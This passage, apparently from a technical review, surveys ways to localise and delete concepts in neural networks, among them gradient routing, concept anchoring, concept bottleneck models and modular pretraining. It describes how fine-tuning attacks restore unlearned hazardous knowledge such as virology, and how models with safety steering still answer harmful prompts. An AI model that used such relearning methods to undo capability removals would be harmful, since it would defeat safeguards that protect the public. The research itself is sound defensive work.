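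It is also difficult to compare the circuits of two models, for instance before and after an attempt to remove a concept. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compared a dense model with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero. Their circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more, but many heads had tied scores, and the program broke the ties by a fixed rule. When it broke them at random, the overlap fell sharply.

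### Describing one weight at a time

Most of these problems arise because the search starts from a chosen task and switches off nearly the whole model. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided both choices in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They switched off one MLP weight at a time, left the rest of the model running, and looked for the texts where this changed the model's predictions.

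For each weight, they collected the places in the text where switching it off had the most effect. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each of which tries to predict from the nearby tokens where the weight matters. For example, a program might pick out every "import" or "from" in Python code. To test a description, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the description applies:

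recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the description applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off everywhere − normal loss)

The inverse is a second number, calculated like recovery but with the weight on only where the description does not apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Suppose switching off a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight on only at "import" and "from", the loss is 0.0001 above normal, so recovery is 0.9. With the weight on everywhere else, the loss is 0.00095 above normal, so the inverse is 0.05. The score is 0.9, above the threshold of 0.75. A description that applies everywhere would also pass, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, so the researchers rejected any description that covers more than half of the text. Under that limit, a random description scores at most about 0.5, because its score is about equal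 to the share of the text it covers.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed each test. The first test used the same text the language model had used to write the descriptions, and the second used new text. The strictest test used ten new samples and required a weight's average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
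| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

An earlier abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reported 17 to 35 percent for the sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for the dense ones, consistent with the second test. All the figures are lower on the strictest test, but the sparse models' advantage is much clearer. Drori's two models are the best comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The percentages also vary with the language model that writes the descriptions, by up to about 30 points on the looser test, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

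This evidence for weight-sparse training does not depend on pruning for a task. A neuron's incoming weights can also reveal more than its activity does. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mostly to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that responds to verbs of speaking, such as "whispered", has weights that lower its activation on "thought" and "believed". This effect would not appear in the texts that activate the neuron most.

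But even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. These weights may have no simple role, or one that is hard to express as a short program about nearby tokens. One weight in the circuit that closes strings scored −0.98 when the program could look only at the current token, and 0.83 when it could also look at the previous eight. Such a program could hardly express "this passage is about a person", so weights that serve more abstract concepts may be among those that failed.

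Even a good description of a weight covers only when the weight matters, not what it computes. The test can also miss a concept that the model stores twice, because it switches off only one thing at a time.

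## Training that gives a chosen concept a fixed place

The penalties and limits described so far apply to a whole network, and training determines where each concept goes. An auditor has to find the concept and work out what else shares its units. Another approach is to choose one concept in advance, such as hazardous knowledge about viruses, and reserve a place for it before training starts, while the rest of the network trains as usual. The auditor then knows where to look and what to delete. But deletion removes the concept without damaging anything else only if the reserved place holds all of the concept and nothing else.

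### Controlling which weights learn from which data

Training alternates between two steps. In the forward pass, the network makes a prediction and the program calculates the loss. In the backward pass, the program works back from the loss to find how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward pass alone but block parts of the backward pass, depending on the data. They replace a unit's activation a with

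m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where m is a number called the mask, and stop(a) has the same value as a but counts as a constant in the backward pass. The sum always equals a, so the prediction does not change. The learning signal that passes back through the unit, however, is multiplied by m. If m is 1, the weights leading into the unit learn as usual. If m is 0, they learn nothing from this example.

Suppose a layer has two units and an auditor wants unit 1 to hold the concept of Spanish. On Spanish texts the mask is 1 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2, and on other texts the values are swapped. Spanish texts then train only unit 1. But both units take part in every prediction, so unit 2 may learn something from other texts that also helps with Spanish.

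### Digits that are hard to separate

Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers, called the encoding, and then rebuilds the input from that list. Their autoencoder compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed images of the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and images of the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16.

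To check the split, they trained an extra decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the second half alone. Training this decoder did not affect the encoding, so the decoder served as a probe. The table gives the decoder's average error under several kinds of training. The "penalties" push the numbers in the encoding towards zero and, in the first two rows, also discourage correlations between the two halves.

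| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Only digits 5–9, no routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only digits 5–9, no routing, weaker penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

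With routing and penalties, the extra decoder rebuilt digits 5 to 9 well but drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without penalties, routing did not separate the groups. The extra decoder could rebuild both groups or neither from the second half, depending on how the main decoder was set up.

The fifth row is the most important for an auditor. The encoder had never seen a digit from 0 to 4, yet its encoding held enough information to rebuild them as accurately as the digits it had seen. *Selective modularity* (2025), a research agenda by two of the same researchers, reports the same effect in reverse, with a decoder accurately rebuilding 5 to 9 from the encodings of an autoencoder that learned 0 to 4. This is probably because digits share strokes, so a network that can encode the curves of a 5 and an 8 can encode most of a 3.

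The agenda calls such capabilities entangled, because learning one means learning the other. Entanglement limits what an auditor can conclude from data filtering (leaving a topic's documents out of training). A network trained without the digit 3 may still encode one. The extra decoder was trained on all ten digits, so the result shows that information about a 3 can be read from the encoding, but not that the original network can draw one.

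The last row suggests that the penalty causes much of the separation, since it leaves the encoder little room for unneeded information. Cloud and colleagues describe the separation of digits as "unnatural" and say it requires heavy penalties and a specific setup. They also split a photograph classifier into two halves of 50 classes each. The split worked, but the classifier became considerably less accurate.

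### A dimension for California

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the learning signal in layers 6 to 18 to every number in the residual stream except the first. After training, "California" was the token whose score depended most on that number, relative to the rest of the stream. Two variants of it came next, followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida" and "Arizona", even though the researchers had blocked the signal only for "California".

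Shifting this one number could also steer the model. With a shift of −30 after layer 10, four of the five samples printed in the paper mentioned California, and the fifth was about the nervous system.

The dimension seems to have come to represent American states and other things besides. The 300 closest tokens include "Japan", "almonds" and "Schwarzenegger", but also "timeout" and "villain". Deleting the dimension to remove California would probably also damage the model's representation of Oregon. The routing controlled where California went but did not keep other words out of that dimension, because they could still use every dimension. The list of tokens also does not show that the other dimensions are free of California.

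### How a reserved place attracts related examples

Cloud and colleagues use the term absorption for a model's tendency to learn from unlabelled examples of a concept in the same place where labelled examples have already put that concept. They propose that this happens in three steps. Labelled examples create useful features in the reserved place. These features then help the model predict related text that has no label. Because the model already predicts this text fairly well, training is less likely to create the same features elsewhere.

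The usual loss for language models shows how the last step could work. When the model gives the correct next word a probability of p, the learning signal for that word's score has size 1 − p. If, to use made-up numbers, the reserved place raises p from 0.01 to 0.9 on an unlabelled text about California, the signal that reaches the rest of the network falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Because the signal is not zero, the rest of the network may still learn some of the concept.

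Cloud and colleagues tested whether absorption makes deletion work with incomplete labels by training small language models on children's stories, about a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers and routed labelled tree stories to them. After training, they deleted these neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories. When some tree stories had no label, this raised the loss on tree stories more than data filtering did. Filtering removed only the labelled tree stories, so the model still learned from the unlabelled ones.

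A comparison with another design supports their explanation. That design sent labelled tree stories through one set of blocks and all other text through another. Deleting the tree blocks removed knowledge of trees only when every tree story had a label. Otherwise, the ordinary blocks learned about trees from the unlabelled stories, which the tree blocks did not process. Absorption therefore seems to require the reserved units to be active on unlabelled examples too. *Selective modularity* notes the same problem in designs that turn a module on and off with a gate.

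The loss might also have risen because the model had learned only to avoid certain words. On the words most typical of tree stories, the original neurons had a negative mask, so they learned to make those words less likely. Cloud and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing the model with deleted neurons to a model trained without tree stories. The model with deleted neurons had a lower loss on the routed words and a higher loss on the other words in tree stories. This is evidence against mere avoidance of the routed words, but it also means that deletion made the other words harder to predict than if the model had never been trained on tree stories.

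The damage extended to other stories and grew with the amount of routed data. After deletion, one story about a girl named Lily contained the phrase "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". When all the tree stories had labels, data filtering was also the method most resistant to retraining on 64 of them. Cloud and colleagues tried deleting virology in a similar way from a model with 700 million parameters.

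They also used routing to separate two behaviours in an agent that could walk to a diamond or a ghost in a small grid. One module learned from episodes labelled as ending at a diamond, another from those labelled as ending at a ghost, and both from unlabelled episodes. With only the diamond module switched on, the agent sought diamonds even in places where outcomes could not be labelled during training. It still walked onto a ghost if one lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Switching off the ghost module removed the tendency to seek ghosts but did not teach the agent to avoid them.

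### An axis for red

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, also reserve a place for one concept, but they do it by adding terms to the loss. Their autoencoder compresses a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers. It then rescales these numbers so that the encoding has length 1. The chosen concept is "red", and its place is the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0). For each example with the label "red", training adds a cost proportional to

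1 − z·v

where z is the encoding. The cost is 0 when z points along v, 1 when it is at right angles, and 2 when it points the opposite way. Another term applies to all colours and keeps their encodings from bunching together.

Labelling about 83 of the 96,064 examples in a training run, or 0.09 percent, was enough. The labels were also noisy. Pure red got one only 8 percent of the time, and by the researchers' formula an orange halfway between red and yellow would get one about 0.8 percent of the time. However, the examples repeat only 512 colours, so each colour appears nearly 190 times and pure red gets about 15 labels, which makes the small percentage less impressive than it sounds.

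Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of the encoding that points towards red while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that lead into and out of the first axis. They tested both methods on a model with only the attraction term and on one that also pushed colours away from the axis. The table gives the increase in squared error from a starting value close to zero.

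| Colour | Attraction only: suppression | Attraction only: weights zeroed | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grey | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the model replaced red with a random colour, the expected error would be about a third. Pure red is (1, 0, 0), and if the random colour's values r, g and b are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then (1 − r)², g² and b² each average 1/3.

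When training used only attraction, zeroing the weights destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. The network had placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end of the same axis, and zeroing the weights erases both ends. Suppression spared cyan because it acts only on encodings that point towards red.

Two repulsion terms keep other colours off the axis reserved for red. One pushes every colour off the axis, including red, and the other pushes colours away from the axis's negative end. Neither term needs labels. Both are strong early in training, to clear the axis, and then weaken while the attraction term pulls red into the cleared space. In the resulting five-dimensional model, zeroing the weights for that axis removed red and left cyan intact.

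The researchers summarise selectivity with R², which measures how well the error on each colour follows from its similarity to red. For zeroed weights, R² was 0.37 with attraction only and 0.98 with repulsion. The first figure appears to use the square of the similarity and the second its cube, so they are not strictly comparable, and the errors on cyan are clearer evidence. These results are for the best of 60 training runs. Across all 60 runs with repulsion, R² for zeroed weights averaged 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so some runs isolate red less well.

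### Why the axis has to be exclusive

Zeroing an axis changes the encoding of every input with a nonzero value on it, whatever concept that value represents. This is why deleting unit 1 in the two-unit example at the start damaged chess and recipes. The attraction term fixes the value for red but doesn't constrain other colours, so it lets an auditor locate red without making red safe to delete. Safe deletion also requires all unrelated colours to have a value of zero on the axis, which repulsion encourages.

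Complete removal also requires that the other axes hold no trace of red. The fixed length helps because it makes the squares of the five numbers add up to 1, so if red has the value 1 on its own axis, the other four numbers must be zero. But if its value is only 0.95, the other four have a combined length of about 0.31. Once the auditor zeroes the red axis, the network rescales those four numbers to length 1, making them more than three times as large, and a new decoder might then learn to recognise red from them.

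The encoder's earlier layers receive the full red input even when the value is a perfect 1. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that the encoding before rescaling may be unusually small for red, which would reveal that someone had removed the colour. It is not known whether this could help an attacker restore it. A follow-up post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, says that geometry bounds the side effects of deletion, but the value of 1/3 is an expected error for red itself, and the lack of damage to cyan is a measured result.

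The post names transformers as the most pressing next step, so the method had not yet been tested where auditors most need it. In the autoencoder, all the information the decoder receives about the input must pass through five numbers. In a transformer, information about a concept can bypass a reserved axis through other parts of the residual stream, or through attention to earlier words that still contain it. It is also unclear which layers should have the reserved axis.

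Exclusivity is also harder to apply to texts than to colours. Each input to the autoencoder is a single colour, but a text can be in Spanish and about chess. If "Spanish" had the value 1 on its own axis in an encoding of length 1, the encoding could not also represent chess. A language model would need a weaker version, in which the encoding of a Spanish text has some fixed share of its length on the axis. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest applying a weak attraction to every token of a labelled passage. They also expect that reserving axes for many concepts could make training difficult, although a model might need only a few for safety.

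The post says that its authors had overlooked gradient routing and that it works differently from anchoring. Gradient routing limits which weights learn from an example, while anchoring shapes the activations directly. Neither method alone guarantees that a concept is represented only in its assigned place. In the digit experiment, routing also needed penalties on the activations to separate the two halves.

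### A language model with named concepts

A designer can also add a whole layer of labelled concepts instead of reserving a place for just one. A concept bottleneck model first scores each concept on a list, then predicts the answer from those scores. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies a version of this to Steerling-8B, the company's language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model learns by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one.

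The concept layer comes after the transformer's last layer and before the final step that scores possible words. It divides the transformer's output h into three parts:

h = known + unknown + remainder

The known part is a sum over 33,732 labelled concepts, each with a learned direction multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The unknown part has the same form, but the model learns its concepts during training and they have no labels. The remainder is whatever these two parts don't capture. Because the last step is linear, the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. An auditor can therefore see, for example, how much the concept "Risk and Danger" raised the score of a particular word.

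To get labels, Guide Labs had a language model describe 44 million passages with short tags, then grouped the tags into concepts. A smaller model used these concepts to label about 1.5 trillion tokens of text. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each concept's name fitted the words most strongly associated with it. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. This is evidence that the names make sense, but it doesn't show that a concept's score in the model measures only that concept.

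The labels apply to passages, not to single words. The model combines its scores kₜ for a concept on each token t of a passage into

passage score = 1 − the product of (1 − kₜ) over all tokens

A combined score of 0.78 can come from one token scoring 0.78 or from 150 tokens scoring 0.01 each. The training target does not distinguish these cases, so a low score on one token is weak evidence that the model is not using the concept there.

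Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also reports that larger versions predict the labelled concepts more accurately, and that their predictions depend more on the concepts and less on the remainder.

### Audits of outputs

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses these scores to trace harmful answers to the concepts behind them and to similar passages in the training data. It also lowers the scores of certain concepts and copies in the pattern of scores that goes with the reply "I cannot help with that". On a set of prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm, these two interventions together reduced the share that drew a harmful answer from 80 to 29 percent.

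These results concern control of what the model writes, so they do not show whether it lacks a concept. The weights do not change, and copying the pattern of a refusal would make a model refuse whether or not it knew the answer. Even with this control, the model still gives a harmful answer to nearly three in ten prompts.

The links to training data are also limited, because Guide Labs retrieves passages by similarity and says that it does not estimate whether they caused an answer. In one of its examples, the model writes that Barack Obama was the 44th president, and the retrieved passage is about Abraham Lincoln, the 16th. That passage is similar to the answer but could not have taught the model this fact.

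### What the scores and the unlabelled part can hold

In concept bottleneck models, a concept's score can also carry information about something else, which is known as concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. The score might be 0.95 for texts about men's sport and 0.85 for texts about women's. Both scores are high, as the label requires, but if the direction for sport favours "he" over "she", the model can use the difference to choose a pronoun, even after an auditor sets every gender score to zero. The model could also spread information thinly over many of its 33,732 scores, which would be harder to notice.

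Guide Labs tries to prevent leakage by sometimes replacing the model's own scores with the correct labels during training, since the labels carry no extra information. Training begins with the labels used every time, and their share then falls to a lower, steady level. As the model relies more on its own scores, it has more opportunity to put other information into them.

The unlabelled parts are a larger problem for a claim of absence. The remainder is defined as h minus the other two parts, so unless some of it is dropped, the three parts add up to exactly h and the layer excludes no information. Training drops some of the remainder at random to reduce the model's reliance on it, but the unknown part stays and may represent any concept that is not on the list. If the labelling model misses a concept in a passage, training also lowers that concept's score there, which can push the model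 to represent it in the unknown part instead.

Another term in the loss penalizes covariance between the known and unknown parts, to keep the unknown part from copying the known one. But in the earlier example of the matching languages, the concept had zero covariance with the two variables that determine it. If the known part held the concept and the unknown part held those variables, the penalty would be zero, and an auditor who deleted the concept from the known part would leave a second copy in the unknown part.

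Another limit is that the layer describes h only after the transformer has finished its computation, but the model may use a concept earlier. An early layer could recognise that a text is in Spanish and the model could use this to choose the next word, while h mainly encodes the chosen word. The "Spanish" score could then be low even though the answer depended on the concept, so an auditor would still have to examine the earlier layers.

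## Language models with removable modules, tested by retraining

After deleting the part of a language model reserved for a concept, an auditor can run a relearning test, which fine-tunes the model to see how quickly the concept returns. If the deletion removed the model's knowledge of biology, for example, the model should need about as much text to regain it as a similar model that never learned biology. Relearning tests are the closest researchers have come to a practical test of whether a concept is absent, though they cannot show that a model is unable to work the concept out.

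### Filtering and unlearning

Researchers compare removable modules with data filtering and with unlearning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program flagged every document containing two or more listed keywords. The strictest filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder one used a classifier to restore the harmless ones in the last stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about the filtered topic, whereas several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards.

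The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them, so they must have learned enough biology to interpret those facts. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

Unlearning starts from a model that already knows the topic. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied then-current unlearning methods, mainly to Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the questions it was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of historical events, so the fine-tuning could hardly have taught the model the other answers. Yet its accuracy on them returned to at least 88 percent of its original level. This figure includes lucky guesses,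 but guessing explains far less than 88 percent. If the original model scored 70 percent on four-option questions, for example, pure guessing would reach 36 percent of that score. The results suggest that the information was still in the weights, as do Shone and Dunlap's more recent tests of cybersecurity knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean to remove a fact from the weights. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not in 1948. If unlearning really removed the date, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way. In symbols,

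I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

They criticise tests of relearning speed for usually lacking a reliable baseline. If a model recovers a topic after 100 steps, it is hard to tell whether the knowledge was hidden or the model learned it again. A filtered model provides a baseline, but someone has to train it. Testing on independent facts avoids the problem, but most facts within a broad concept such as biology help a model infer others.

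### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a new version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer for the topic they want to remove, then treat each text according to its label. For biology, the rules are:

| Text | Parameters used to predict | Parameters updated |
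|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved ones only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confirmed as another topic | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

The last rule trains the model to work without the reserved parameters. Unlabelled text can update every parameter, so the method relies on absorption to concentrate biology knowledge from that text in the reserved ones. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

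The original version of gradient routing blocked the learning signal at a unit's activation. This kept the signal from reaching other weights through that unit, even when they should have learned from it, while the weights leading out of the unit could still learn from the routed text. The new version calculates the learning signal for every weight as usual, then discards the updates to weights that shouldn't learn from the text.

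A reader of an earlier forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, objected that the learning signal would flow back through the reserved weights and teach earlier layers the same material. Selective masking prevents this only for labelled text.

### How quickly biology returns

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They also took an ordinary model and applied RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on the unwanted topic.

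They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology text and other text until its loss on biology matched the ordinary model's loss before unlearning.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective masking, reserved parameters deleted | 350 | 92 million |

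The training set contains about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7 percent of 3.7 billion), so 92 million is about two thirds as much. The unlearned model needed about a tenth as much. This is good evidence that deletion did more than suppress the knowledge.

The model with deleted parameters was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered ones, which alone could make it relearn more slowly. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models started with the same loss on general knowledge. The model with deleted parameters then needed about as many steps to relearn as the one with the weak filter. But its loss on biology fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

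They also converted each loss into the amount of computation an ordinary model would need to reach it. After deletion, their model predicted biology about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1 percent of the usual computation. The filtered models matched one trained with 4 to 5 percent, probably because articles on other subjects still contained some biology. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 5 or 6 percent (the paper gives both figures).

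Performance suffered more on subjects close to biology. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, an ordinary model would have needed 38 percent less computation to reach this model's loss. The figure was 7 percent for the weak filter and 67 percent for the strict filter. Because these subjects share knowledge with biology, any method that removes enough biology will probably damage performance on them too.

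An appendix to the paper reports that, even before deletion, the model's loss on biology was no better than an ordinary model would reach with 15 percent of the computation. The reserved parameters had never learned the topic well, so the relearning experiment resembles filtering more than removing something a model knows thoroughly. With looser rules and more reserved units, the model learned biology much better, with a shortfall of 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent afterwards, but the relearning figures in the table come from the strict version.

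### Leakage from unlabelled text

To measure how much a model learns outside the reserved place, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and defined

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or about 0.7 percent. Under filtering, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns from unlabelled Spanish in the ordinary way.

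In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent as long as no more than 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more, even though the reserved part was the same size in every model and so made up a larger share of the smaller ones.

These figures may be too low. Deleting parameters can leave a model giving far too low a probability to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model still has useful knowledge of Spanish. In their main experiments, the researchers corrected for this by learning a constant for each token and adding it to that token's score, but they did not do so when measuring leakage. They also chose at random which stories to leave unlabelled. A real classifier might consistently miss certain kinds of document, such as cookery articles that contain biology, and the labelled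 examples might then teach the reserved parameters little that applies to the missed documents.

The deletion also leaves in place the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. In this experiment, they were trained on text in both languages. They may still distinguish Spanish words from English ones, so a model that can barely predict Spanish could still recognise it.

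### A module for each topic

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several topics at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules, adds a small MLP for each topic beside the main MLP in every layer. The output of the combined layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the main MLP, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. Deleting a module means permanently setting its m to 0.

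When the model trains on virology text, the main MLP and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the text, while the rest of the model learns from it only with a set probability. On general text, the main MLP always learns. Training sometimes switches on a random module too, so that the model works well whichever modules are on.

In experiments on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared parameters learned from a module's topic. To compare results they use a compute ratio. They first fit a curve L(s) to an ordinary model's loss on a topic after s training steps:

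L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Inverting the curve gives the number of steps that correspond to any loss. Then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

If the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps and reached the tested model's loss at step 60,000, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio should be near 1 for a topic the model should keep and as low as possible for a topic it should lose.

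When the shared parameters never learned directly from the special topics, the ratio was 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on forgotten ones. When they always learned directly from those topics, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Sharing knowledge therefore improves performance on the topics a user keeps but makes the forgotten topics harder to remove.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each topic had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The shared parameters learned from about half of the batches on the special topics, so unlike a filtered model, they were exposed to virology. But deleting the modules gave results close to those of separately filtered models, both before and after fine-tuning. The unlearning method MaxEnt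 also raised the loss on the removed topics, but fine-tuning reversed most of the effect.

With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of topics, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. Virology performance stayed steady when the researchers switched on all four modules, although they had never trained the model that way.

They also tested a simpler design that makes it easier to argue that a model lacks a concept. They trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each topic. Removing the adapters restores the exact model that had not seen those topics, so no leakage is possible if the labels are right. This design matched the modules on most measures but performed worse when several adapters were on at once.

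### Missing labels and larger models

The two designs differ most when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled text as general text, while the modular model trained on it with every module on.

| Method | Compute ratio, general text | Compute ratio, forgotten topics |
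|---|---|---|
| Modules | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The modules removed the topics much better, though general performance was slightly worse. Roland and colleagues attribute the better removal to absorption but say they have not tested that explanation directly. Shilov and colleagues had found some support for it in their bilingual model, where unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved parameters more, relative to their size, than it changed the rest.

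In the half-labelled test, the missing labels were also random. Roland and colleagues suggest further research on label errors that depend on the content.

They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. The compute ratio on forgotten topics fell as the models grew, whether they used modules, adapters or filtering. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which it can pick up from other text, while more of a large model's improvement on virology comes from text about virology. But the ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the larger models still predict the forgotten topics better than the smaller ones.

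The trend in fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the attacker had 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 0.5 million tokens, for each forgotten topic at every model size. That was roughly 22 percent of the approximately 2.4 million tokens on each topic in the smallest model's training set, but only 0.2 percent of the amount in the largest model's. A sample of the same size would probably restore less of the largest model's missing knowledge.

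The retraining budget is also small compared with the other studies. Shilov and colleagues used up to 92 million tokens of biology, and O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents an attacker with limited resources, and that more retraining should partly restore even a filtered model's knowledge. The test can therefore expose knowledge that a little retraining recovers, as it did with MaxEnt, but it doesn't show how the models compare after 100 million tokens.

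### Facts from a single article

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) made much smaller units of knowledge removable. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and treated every article as separately removable. Each layer has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool are also on when the model processes that article.

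Training updates the shared neurons on every article, so they tend not to retain a fact that appears only once. The article's own 100 neurons are off most of the time, so other articles interfere with them less. Once these neurons have learned the fact, training pushes the shared neurons less to learn it.

To test the model, the researchers asked it to fill in blanks and calculated

truth ratio = (probability of the right answer) / (average probability of plausible wrong answers)

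after adjusting the probabilities for the length of each answer. They counted a ratio above 1 as knowing the fact. They then switched off the article's neurons and switched on those of the most similar article instead. For comparison, they trained a model without the target articles.

When an article was left out, the model kept facts that also appeared in other articles and lost most facts that appeared only in that one. It could still answer questions about some of the latter, but so could the retrained model, by inferring the answers from related knowledge. This result helps auditors distinguish remembering a fact from being able to work it out, because leaving out an article removes only the memory.

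Switching neurons off does not change any weights, so anyone with the weights and the article's title could switch them on again. Ghosal and colleagues say that zeroing the parameters would make the removal permanent. But about 75,000 articles use each neuron in the pool (6 million × 100/8,000). Permanently deleting one article would barely affect another, because two articles share only 1.25 of these neurons on average. But after 55 deletions, about half the pool would be gone, since (1 − 100/8,000)⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5.

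In a second experiment, they made the seven Harry Potter books removable from a model that also learned from web pages. They then turned off the relevant neurons and fine-tuned the model on part of the books. It learned the rest about as quickly as a model trained without the books. Fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method within 10 steps. The comparison model may still have learned about Harry Potter from web pages, so the similar learning speed does not show that the characters are unknown to the model with its neurons off.

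A test with only fill-in-the-blank questions may also miss other forms of the same knowledge. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes small sets of attention heads and neurons that a model needs in order to use a fact in one task but not in another. An auditor who removed the set for one task could leave the fact available for other tasks.

### Removing a behaviour

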